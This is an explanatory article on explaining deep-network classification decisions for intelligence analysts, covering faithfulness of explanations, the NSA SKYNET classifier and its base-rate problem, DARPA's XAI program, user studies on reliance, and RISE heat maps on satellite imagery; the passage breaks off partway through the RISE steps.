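# Explaining the classification decisions of deep neural networks in intelligence agencies

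## What it means to explain a classification decision

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a passage of text or a radio signal, to one of several categories. Classification in this sense is unrelated to marking documents secret. Intelligence agencies want classifiers because they collect more data than their staff can look at. In *Seeing Is Believing For Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA that appears to date from 2017, Jason Matheny described imagery as the area where data most overwhelm the US intelligence community. Matheny was then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the community's research arm.

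Deep neural networks are the usual classifiers for images and for much text and sound. A network outputs a category and a number, but no reason for the result. An analyst deciding whether to act on that output may well want to know why the network assigned one category rather than another. Researchers use "explanation" here to mean an account, in pictures, words or numbers, of why a model produced a particular output.

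### From an input to a class score

A deep network takes in a list of numbers. For a colour image, these are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, so a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels comes to 150,528 numbers. The first layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and an offset, and typically sets any negative sum to zero. This can be written as h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and there are often dozens of layers. Training usually starts the weights at random and then shifts them slightly, over many labelled examples, in whatever direction reduces the error.

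The last layer produces one raw number z_c for each category c. The softmax function turns the raw numbers into class scores:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A hypothetical network with three categories, tank, truck and bus, might give a photograph of a tank raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, 64.7, which gives class scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax scores are always positive and sum to one, which makes them look like probabilities. A threshold then turns a score into a decision, for instance to flag every image with a tank score above 0.8. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed tanks but increases the number of false alarms, so people have to choose it by judging which error is worse.

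A high class score does not explain why the network chose that class, and the score can be high for a bad reason. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Suppose the same network receives a photograph of a cow and outputs raw numbers of −3, −6 and −7. The tank score is 0.94, higher than for the real tank, because the three scores must add up to one and "tank" is the least bad fit.

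A neural network can be accurate in testing and still base its decisions on irrelevant features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a medical case in which a network had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and had no medical content. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue because it predicts the right category in the training data but is no real sign of it, and a network can assign a class score of 0.99 on the basis of one.

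Reading a network's weights does not help explain a decision. Anyone who holds the network can print them all, but a single layer that connects 150,528 inputs to 1,000 outputs has about 150 million. Image networks reuse weights across positions and so need fewer, though usually still millions. A single weight also has no fixed meaning, because its effect on the output depends on the weights before and after it and on which sums fell below zero for that particular input. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow its internal steps.

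Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says a model can be a black box for two reasons: it is too complicated for anybody to comprehend, as deep networks tend to be, or it is proprietary. Her example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its documentation indicates that people could understand it well enough if the company published it. A network that an agency buys from a contractor could be both too complicated and proprietary.

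### Three questions that pass for one

A request to "explain the model" may be a request for any of three things.

Explaining a classification decision may mean explaining why the model produced a particular output in a single case. Attribution methods do this by giving each part of the input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the result. In Rudin's example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with $1,000 less debt.

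Explaining a classification decision may also mean describing how the model works in general. A common method for this is the partial dependence plot, one of several that *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tests. The analyst sets one feature, say age, to 20 in every record, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 21, 22 and so on. The resulting curve shows the average effect of age, so it may be a poor guide to an unusual record.

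Finally, explaining a decision may mean saying when the model will fail. This requires tests on data unlike the training data, since a heat map of a past image does not provide the answer and a curve of averages provides only part of it. Rudin points out that accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital merely buys new x-ray equipment.

The difference matters in practice because a class score is rarely the only evidence available. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. Similarly, an analyst who has a class score and an informant's report needs to know what went into the score to tell whether the report adds something new or counts the same evidence twice.

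### Faithful and convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model used to reach its decision. It is separate from how convincing the explanation looks, and people can easily judge only the latter by eye. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), in summarizing the critics' case, cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods gave intuitively reassuring results even for completely untrained models. Those results could not have reflected anything the models had learned.

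Selbæk and Hammer propose a measure of faithfulness. They consider an explanation faithful if it holds enough information for someone to reconstruct the model's predictions without querying the model again. To test this, they read each feature's effect from the explanation, add up the effects, and check how well the sum reproduces the model's output on records not used to make the explanation. A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the model's average output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scored 0.798. When they shuffled the values inside the explanations, so that the effects kept their size but no longer belonged to the right feature values, SHAP's score fell to −0.416, which is worse than always guessing the average.

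They then scored damaged and intact explanations with several established quality measures. Two of these, complexity and sparseness, give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and both scored the damaged version better. These measures roughly capture whether an explanation is a short, clean list of causes, which is pleasant to read.

Passing the rebuilding test is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, because the test compares only outputs, and two models can agree on outputs while using different features. Rudin gives the standard example. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model without race as an input could produce much the same scores. ProPublica's model may therefore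 have predicted COMPAS's scores fairly accurately while misrepresenting how COMPAS computes them.

### Explaining afterwards or building a readable model

The AFCEA article reports that IARPA requires systems that generate warnings or forecasts to explain to users why they produced them because, according to Matheny, analysts are unlikely to trust a system unless they understand how it gets its results. He also called deep learning methods "fairly opaque to human inspection" and asked how explainability could be added to a system built without it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding a program on the problem.

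Researchers have taken two approaches to Matheny's question. Some explain a black-box model after training, usually with a separate procedure or a second, simpler model, and call the result a post-hoc explanation. Others build a model that people can read in the first place.

Rudin's paper is the best-known case for building readable models, at least for serious decisions. Its central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would be equal to it, so nobody would need the black box any more. Every post-hoc explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

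Even a correct explanation can leave out nearly everything of interest. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". A heat map shows which parts of the image the score comes from, but not what the network does with those pixels. Adding an explanation model also means that both it and the network must be checked when something goes wrong.

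Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, and calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. Her main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a complete model of three rules, which a computer search found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts none. The two models have similar error rates on the Broward data. The longer COMPAS form also leaves more room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error about 73 percent of the time.

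Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally good readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds a theoretical reason to expect equally good readable models to exist. For many tasks, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well (statisticians call this the Rashomon effect), and a large set of good models is likely to contain some simple ones.

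The main reply is that this evidence comes mostly from tables, with columns like age and number of arrests that already mean something. Rudin acknowledges this. She limits her claim chiefly to structured data with meaningful features, and grants that in computer vision, deep learning has greatly improved performance and readability is much harder to define. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a list of three rules about pixels cannot identify a tank. She holds that some forms of readability can still be built into an image model without loss of accuracy, for instance by having it reason from likeness to known examples, but this falls well short of making the whole model readable.

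Black-box models also have a small lead on tabular data. Selbæk and Hammer compared them with readable models on real datasets by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per feature got 0.900 and a plain linear model got 0.883. The gap between 0.917 and 0.900 is larger than the statistical uncertainty, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute it to interactions between features, which a sum of separate curves cannot express. Whether a gain of 0.017 justifies an unreadable model depends on the job, and for many decisions about individual people it probably does not.

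A second reply is that the central argument proves only that an explanation leaves something out, which may not matter for the decision at hand. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) states the opposing view about as strongly as anyone, describing post-hoc explanations as approximations of a system's output from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This is a fair description of a second model fitted to the first one's outputs, but it is too strong for methods that compute their result from the network's own weights, which is how many heat maps are made. Agencies that work mostly with images, speech and text can seldom use a fully readable model, so their practical task is to find out how faithful a given post-hoc explanation is.

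### A worked example: SKYNET

A real system shows most easily why an analyst needs reasons for a classification. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of top-secret slides from the US National Security Agency dated June 2012, describes a classifier that searched Pakistani mobile-phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept (2015) published the slides from documents that Edward Snowden had provided. The classifier was not a deep network but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Anyone can follow one tree, but hundreds at once are hard to follow, so the forest is a black box because of its complexity. The arithmetic below applies to any classifier, including a deep network.

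The NSA team described each "selector", meaning a phone identifier, by 80 features of its travel and calling behaviour. They had seven known courier phones. To test the method, they held out one, trained the classifier to tell the other six from 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, and checked how high the held-out phone scored. They assumed that the random selectors all belonged to innocent people.

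The team's first and simplest method measured how close each selector came to the average of the known couriers. With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged at least 20 percent of everyone else. At the same miss rate, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 percent. The team then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" to the training data, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

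The team ran the classifier over some 55 million selectors, so even a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent would wrongly flag 99,000 phones, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives. A rate of 0.008 percent would wrongly flag 4,400. The number of innocent people would be somewhat lower if some of them carried more than one phone.

What matters to the analyst is the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers. With T courier phones, N other phones, a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, that share is

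hT / (hT + fN)

The slides give no figure for T, so suppose it is 100. At the 0.18 percent false-alarm rate, the classifier flags 50 couriers and 99,000 other people, so about one flag in 2,000 is correct. At 0.008 percent, it flags 50 couriers and 4,400 others, so about one in 90 is correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the thing sought is very rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is very low. A flag on a phone is therefore weak evidence that its owner is a courier. Even at the lower rate, the analyst needs more information to tell each courier from the 89 other people flagged, and the reason for the flag is an obvious place to start.

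The error rates are uncertain. In a test on 100,000 selectors, a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent corresponds to eight phones. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. It is also unclear from the slides whether the NSA tested and trained on different random selectors. If they were the same, the actual false-alarm rate is higher.

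The figure of 99,000 would apply only if the agency acted on every phone above the threshold, and the slides do not show that it did. They examine the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random draw. The team took this as a hopeful sign. The result shows that the ranking was far from random, but it measures similarity to people the NSA already suspected, which is different from being a courier.

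One of the high scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides list his selector, with the prefix "PROB" (apparently for "probably"), as the highest-scoring of those that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They label him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and list Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept that he belonged to either group. He had built his career on reporting on militants and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said that he had published his interviews openly and that the label made him fear for his safety.

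The accusation against Zaidan probably did not originate with SKYNET. He already had a number on a terrorism watch list, which The Intercept took as a sign of an earlier file, and the slides contain no evidence for the label. The classifier added the observation that his phone's movements and calls resembled a courier's. This may have been true, since a reporter who covers al-Qaeda visits some of the same cities as a man who carries its messages.

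The slide plots his travel but does not list which of the 80 features raised his score. With such a list, an analyst could have asked whether his job explained each of them. The list could not have told her that he was a journalist, which the slide already did, and it would have been useful only if it was faithful to the model. Rudin would also expect a readable model to do well on phone metadata with 80 named features. The only simpler method in the slides did far worse than the forest, but it was crude, and the slides show no attempt at a good simple method.

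How the NSA used the scores is unknown. The June 2012 slides describe their results as preliminary. A second set, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), lists "courier machine learning models" among many searches, including ones for frequent handset swapping and visits to airports. It also provides for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. Neither set shows what that person saw besides the reports, how often they overruled a score, or whether any score led to an arrest or a drone strike. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about SKYNET.

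## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

In 2015, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began planning Explainable AI (XAI), a research program on how AI systems could give reasons for their outputs. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA is part of the Pentagon and is not an intelligence agency, but it chose intelligence analysis as one of the program's two test problems.

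David Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), trace the program's choice to work on data analytics to a common problem for intelligence analysts. Software searches large collections of images, video and text and recommends items to an analyst, who must decide which to report as evidence and which to pursue further. The software often raises false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. Its results can also get worse as new data becomes less like the training data. Even when an item is genuine, the analyst has to judge whether it supports or contradicts a hypothesis.

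A category and a score do little to explain a classification. Gunning and Aha give the example of a classifier that labels a picture "cat" with a score of 0.93. The system they wanted would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would show the user one of the features it had relied on. In their intelligence example, the system reports two trucks performing a loading activity and gives its reasons, and the analyst decides what to do with the report.

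The other test problem was autonomy, meaning drones, robots and other systems that choose their own actions. Operators need to know how these systems will behave on a future mission. DARPA picked the two problems partly because they represent different kinds of machine learning. The analyst's problem is classification, while an autonomous system usually learns by trial and error.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a program update, listed what users would want to know from a system: why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct an error. A heat map of one image addresses at most the first two questions, so DARPA had set itself a much harder task than producing heat maps.

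### Teams and test data

Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable systems. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both, so eight worked on problems like those of an intelligence analyst. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

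In the 18-month first phase, each team demonstrated its methods on test problems of its own choosing. DARPA originally planned to have the teams work on common problems in the 30-month second phase, but dropped this plan because the program's managers came to think they would learn more from a variety of approaches in many domains. Because the teams worked on different problems, such as cooking videos and photographs of birds, nobody can rank their methods by their results.

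The psychology team also had to scale back its plans. DARPA had asked it to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the developers' results. The managers later called this "a bridge too far". The team produced a descriptive model instead, which the evaluator used to decide what to measure.

Most of the test data were public and had little to do with intelligence. The analytics teams worked with everyday photographs, films, news sites and social media posts. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley also listed xView, a public collection of satellite images. The program's results are therefore evidence about methods an agency might adopt, not about any system analysts were using.

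### Three ways to get an explanation

DARPA grouped the methods into three strategies, which it called deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction.

Deep explanation means changing a deep network, or adding to it, so that it explains its answers. Raytheon BBN Technologies used this strategy in EQUAS, a system that answers questions about images and video. The researchers first matched individual neurons with named concepts, such as wheels and handlebars. One way to do this is to run many pictures through a network and see which parts of the pictures make a given neuron respond most strongly. For a new image, EQUAS translates the active neurons into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It can also highlight the parts of the image linked to the most influential neurons, retrieve similar cases from the training data, and give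 reasons for rejecting other answers.

The sentence is only as reliable as the match between the neurons and their names. A neuron labelled "wheel" might also respond to dinner plates, and the network might rely partly on neurons that nobody has labelled. The sentence would read just as fluently in either case, so the user could not detect the problem from it.

The second strategy, interpretable models, is to build a model whose structure people can follow. The team led by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a system that turns video into a parse graph, a diagram that breaks a scene down into objects, parts, actions and their relations in space, time and cause. The underlying model is an and-or graph, in which "and" nodes list parts that must occur together and "or" nodes list alternatives. In a hypothetical graph, "loading" might require a vehicle, a person and a box moving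 from the person to the vehicle, while "vehicle" might be either a van or a flatbed truck. When a user asks why the system reported loading, a second component finds the relevant piece of the graph and shows the parts and the confidence at each step. It can also trace what would have happened if someone had acted differently. UCLA demonstrated the system on a network of video cameras.

The graph makes only part of the system readable, because deep networks supply its lowest-level features. The user can see that a "box" led to "loading", but not why the network classified a patch of pixels as a box. Rudin concedes a similar limit for computer vision.

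In model induction, researchers experiment on a model without changing it and use the results to build a second, more readable model of its behaviour. Charles River Analytics did this with CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), which it demonstrated on a network that detects pedestrians. A user first defines concepts that matter in the domain. CAMEL then looks for the network's internal representations of those concepts, systematically includes or removes them, and records how the output changes. It builds a causal model from these experiments and uses it to write a short narrative about why the network made a prediction.

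Intervening in this way gives better evidence than matching a model's outputs. Removing one concept while keeping the others can separate the effects of features that are correlated in the data, at least if the removal changes nothing else, whereas an approximation like ProPublica's of COMPAS cannot. But CAMEL can test only the concepts that somebody has thought of. If a pedestrian detector relies on a camera artefact, the causal model will leave it out unless a user suspects it and defines it as a concept.

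### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA began with the assumption that accurate models tend to be hard to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph in which deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while decision trees rank the opposite way. The graph is "notional", meaning that it is not based on measurements. As the previous section described, Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary.

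The program aimed to give designers more options along the curve between accuracy and explainability, not to settle this dispute. Designers who needed high accuracy could choose a deep network that was more explainable than before, and those who needed clear reasons could choose a more accurate readable model.

By 2021 the program's managers had found some evidence that explainability can improve accuracy. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra feedback, such as a penalty for a bad explanation as well as for a wrong answer, and that this pushes it to learn better representations. They added that this may not always be true.

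Matt Turek, who took over the program from Gunning in 2019, gives the example of Guided Zoom in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. Guided Zoom is a method from the Berkeley team for telling apart very similar categories, such as variants of an aircraft. A classifier proposes some likely categories for an image. An explanation method then finds the evidence in the image for each category, and the system compares it with the evidence that the classifier used for that category in training. If the evidence for the leading category does not match well, the system can switch to another.

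Guided Zoom raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on a set of aircraft images, from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, and from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs. On the aircraft images, it removed about one error in nine. These gains are useful, and they are evidence against the idea that an explanation method must reduce accuracy. The results do not show whether readable models can match deep networks, the subject of DARPA's graph, because Guided Zoom is an addition to a deep network. Some of the improvement may come simply from processing part of the image a second time.

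### How the teams measured explanations

Gunning and Aha argue that examining the model alone cannot show how effective an explanation is, because explanations are meant to help people. DARPA therefore required experiments with users. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, developers test very few explainable AI systems on people.

The evaluation plan compared four conditions. One group of participants used the explainable system with its explanations, and a second used the same system with the explanations hidden. A third group saw only partial explanations, to help identify which parts of an explanation matter. The control group used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations.

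A study needs both the control group and the group with hidden explanations, because an explainable system may use a different model from the best available one. In a hypothetical example, analysts get 80 percent of cases right with the standard system, 76 percent with the explainable system when its explanations are hidden, and 82 percent when they can see the explanations. The explanations add six points, but an agency that replaced its standard system would gain only two. Without the control group, researchers would measure the six-point gain but miss the four-point loss from changing the model.

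The teams based their measurements on the psychology team's model of explanation. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task and develop "appropriate trust", which meant knowing when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. The teams could check an explanation against criteria for a good one, ask users whether they were satisfied with it, test whether users could predict the system's decisions in new situations, and measure how well users did the task.

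These measures can give different results. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a classifier that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. Their system explained each decision by showing examples chosen to teach the user why the classifier had made it. In a user study, radiologists predicted the classifier's output better than they predicted the condition itself. They had evidently formed a good mental model of the classifier, but Turek does not report that they diagnosed patients any better.

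Testing a user's mental model of a classifier also indirectly tests the faithfulness of the explanation, since a misleading explanation should make the classifier harder to predict. It is not a strict test, because if a classifier is right 95 percent of the time, a user can predict its output very well by ignoring the explanation and working out the correct answer.

### What the program found

The program held three rounds of evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Turek does not break down the participants by profession, so it is unclear how many, if any, were intelligence analysts.

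Turek reports that users prefer systems that explain their decisions over those that don't. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for unusual cases. If this held for analysts, it would be very useful, because a person can add the most to the classifier in those cases.

Researchers also found that explanations improve performance only when the task is difficult enough for people to need them. Explanations can also make performance worse, because interpreting them takes mental effort that the user could have spent on the task. Results can change over time, so a single session may be a poor guide to how an analyst will use a system after six months.

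The Berkeley team also let people advise a self-driving system through written rules, and the system changed its behaviour in response. This increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. More trust is not necessarily good, but according to Turek the advice also improved safety.

Turek lists these lessons without effect sizes, and the teams studied systems they had built themselves. The finding that users prefer explanations is plausible, but it is little evidence that explanations improve their decisions. The program's managers concluded that there is no universal solution, that different users need different explanations, and that researchers still need better ways to measure whether an explanation works.

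### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help a person and an AI achieve complementary performance, where the team is more accurate than either alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In such cases people would do best to accept every recommendation, so anything that made them more compliant would look like an improvement.

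Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. Participants achieved complementary performance with the AI's help. Explanations did not increase it, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows why the accuracy of the AI matters so much. Suppose that a person accepts the AI's advice in a share r of cases, without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the AI has accuracy a and the person has accuracy h, the team's accuracy is

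ra + (1 − r)h = h + r(a − h)

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person is right 70 percent of the time, raising r, the share of the AI's answers that the person accepts, from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the team's accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, even though the person has become no better at spotting the AI's errors. If both are right 80 percent of the time, the same increase leaves the team's accuracy unchanged, and if the AI is less accurate than the person, it lowers the team's accuracy. Real people do not accept advice quite so blindly, but researchers running an experiment with a very accurate AI can easily mistake persuasion for understanding.

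The problem is worse when the target is rare. In the SKYNET illustration, the classifier flagged 50 couriers and 4,400 other people. If an explanation made analysts ten percentage points more likely to accept any flag, they would accept the flags on five more couriers and 440 more innocent people.

Later studies have generally found that explanations add little on average. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did only slightly better than people given the advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. They also did better than people who had no help, in a comparison covering 4,589 participants, but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself.

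Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation, whether attribution, counterfactual or similar examples, made no significant difference to performance. An agency therefore cannot expect to solve the problem just by switching types.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants got 37.0 percent of difficult questions right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. They became more confident, but the explanation made them no more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they would have done far better to accept all of its answers. The reported test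 statistics imply a sample of about 27, presumably participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the explanations.

Explanations can also increase people's reliance on an AI when its prediction is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only a prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a large language model. Participants relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones, and this difference was larger without an explanation. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but its result is hard to reconcile with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong.

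Two other experiments from 2026 had better results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of input. The paper warns against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. But the explanations did not measurably reduce people's willingness to override bad advice, a better result than Bansal and colleagues found.

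The clearest positive case is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), in which a chatbot made claims about a dataset and citations linked each claim to the analytic steps and results behind it. In two experiments with online participants, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. They tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either the program code or no explanation. The experiments did not measure decisions people made using the claims.

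The citations probably worked because they let people check the claim. A heat map usually doesn't. If it highlights the turret of a supposed tank, the analyst learns where the evidence is but still has to decide whether the object is a turret, which she could have tried without the map. An explanation that points to a record she can open, or a calculation she can repeat, can help her find out that the system is wrong. This would also explain why Haag found no reliable difference between the usual types of explanation, since none of them is mainly a means of checking.

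### Experiments with intelligence staff

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who are not analysts. An important exception is *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the National Intelligence University. Stephen Hood, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), recruited 75 analysts with a background in imagery, of whom 47 finished the experiment. They averaged about eight years of experience. They counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with advice from what they believed was an AI agent using six algorithms.

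Some analysts saw only the agent's recommended count. Others saw a format Hood called "high explainability", which gave a table of statistics for six models, along with each model's count. These analysts had to pick the best model themselves by finding the lowest values on two measures of how well a model fits its data. In Hood's example, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26, and the best-fitting model gave 4.

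Analysts who saw the table made fewer errors, 3.94 on average against 6.06. But they did not follow the AI's advice more closely than the others did, so greater reliance on it cannot explain the improvement. After finding a similar pattern in a second experiment, Hood suggested that participants had worked harder on the task.

The table could not have explained a model's answer, because no algorithm had counted the cars. Hood had drawn the advice at random from a range centred on the correct count, without telling the analysts. The table may have helped by slowing them down or making them more careful. The experiment shows that something that looks like an explanation can improve analysts' work without being faithful to any model. It does not show what a real explanation of a deep network would do, and with 47 participants the size of the table's effect is uncertain.

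Hood's second experiment gave 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the NGA a different task, counting errors in text. Half of them could choose between the simple format and the table, and 68 percent of that half preferred the simple format. People with a choice did about as well in either format as people Hood had assigned to the table. Of those with a choice, 89 percent finished, compared with 45 percent of those without one. Hood takes this as evidence that choice improves engagement, which seems reasonable. But the difference in dropout makes the comparison of accuracy less reliable, because the people who finished without a choice may have been unusually diligent.

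Hood also gives a reason to be careful about applying results from online participants to analysts. Experts tend to recognise an answer, while novices reason their way to one, so the two groups may respond differently to advice. In two experiments on choosing films to produce, Hood led some online participants to think of themselves as experts. The others accepted more of the AI's recommendations when these switched between words and percentages after the practice round, although the change gave them no new information. The first group was less affected. But a few minutes of encouragement is a poor substitute for years of work, and Hood calls for tests with real experts.

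No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how explanations of a classifier's decisions affect working intelligence analysts. The closest is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), in which US government analysts received 30 minutes of training in telling real images from AI-generated ones. According to a summary of the study, the 32 analysts' accuracy improved by 9 percentage points, mostly because they recognised more of the real images as real. The training taught them to judge images for themselves, so the result does not show how they would use a classifier's explanation.

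### The XAITK toolkit

DARPA expected the developer teams to hand over prototype software at the end of the program. This software went into the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which has a public website. The toolkit also includes the teams' papers, reports and lessons learned, and covers the program's work on explainable models, the psychology of explanation, and evaluation. It is closer to a research archive than to a finished product that an analyst could install and use.

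The program's managers hoped it would interest anyone who uses AI in operational settings and needs to validate that AI across a wide range of real conditions. An intelligence agency would need to test the program's tools again on its own classifiers and with its own analysts, because the program had developed most of the tools on public data and tried them mainly on unsupervised volunteers and paid online workers.

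## Heat maps for satellite image classifiers

Researchers in DARPA's program tried most of their methods on everyday material, but one method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), has a published example much closer to an imagery analyst's work. RISE makes a heat map for any image classifier. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which the program partly funded, introduced the method. Turek's *Explainable AI*, another set of slides on the program, shows RISE's output for a satellite image from Functional Map of the World, a dataset that IARPA funded. A network gave the image a class score of 63 percent for "solar farm" and 23 percent for "shopping mall", and RISE made a separate heat map for each category.

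### The satellite images

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of 1,047,691 commercial satellite images from 207 countries and territories. *There is no data like more data* (2021) still ranked it as the largest available dataset of its kind. Each image comes with at least one box drawn around a site, and the classifier must assign the box's contents to one of 63 categories. Several of these would interest an intelligence agency, including military facilities, border checkpoints, shipyards and nuclear power plants. The category "false detection" is for boxes that contain none of the other 62.

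Christie and colleagues took likely sites from public maps and had online workers check them against the images, which introduced some bias. The maps contained 1,938 usable wind farm locations in the United States, but the workers rejected many of them, probably because thin towers are hard to see from directly above. The dataset therefore has few American wind farms, and a network trained on it could learn to treat an American landscape as evidence against "wind farm".

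The images also come with metadata, such as the time, the rough location, the angles of the sun and the camera, and the size of a pixel on the ground. A network can combine these with the picture, for instance using the sun's angle and the length of a shadow to estimate a building's height. Christie and colleagues compared networks by F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of a network's "solar farm" answers that are correct and R is the share of real solar farms it finds. A perfect score is 1. For solar farms, a network that used only images scored 0.912, one that used both images and metadata scored 0.927, and one that used only metadata scored 0.424.

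For flooded roads, a model using only metadata scored 0.625, compared with 0.296 for one using only images. Some of the hardest categories to collect, including flooded roads, relied partly on data from humanitarian relief campaigns, so the time and place of an image probably indicated its category. A heat map cannot reveal such a spurious cue because it covers only the pixels. Turek does not name the network in the solar farm example, so it is unclear whether that network used metadata.

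### How RISE makes a heat map

RISE hides random parts of an image many times over and records how the class score responds. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off at random, with equal chances.
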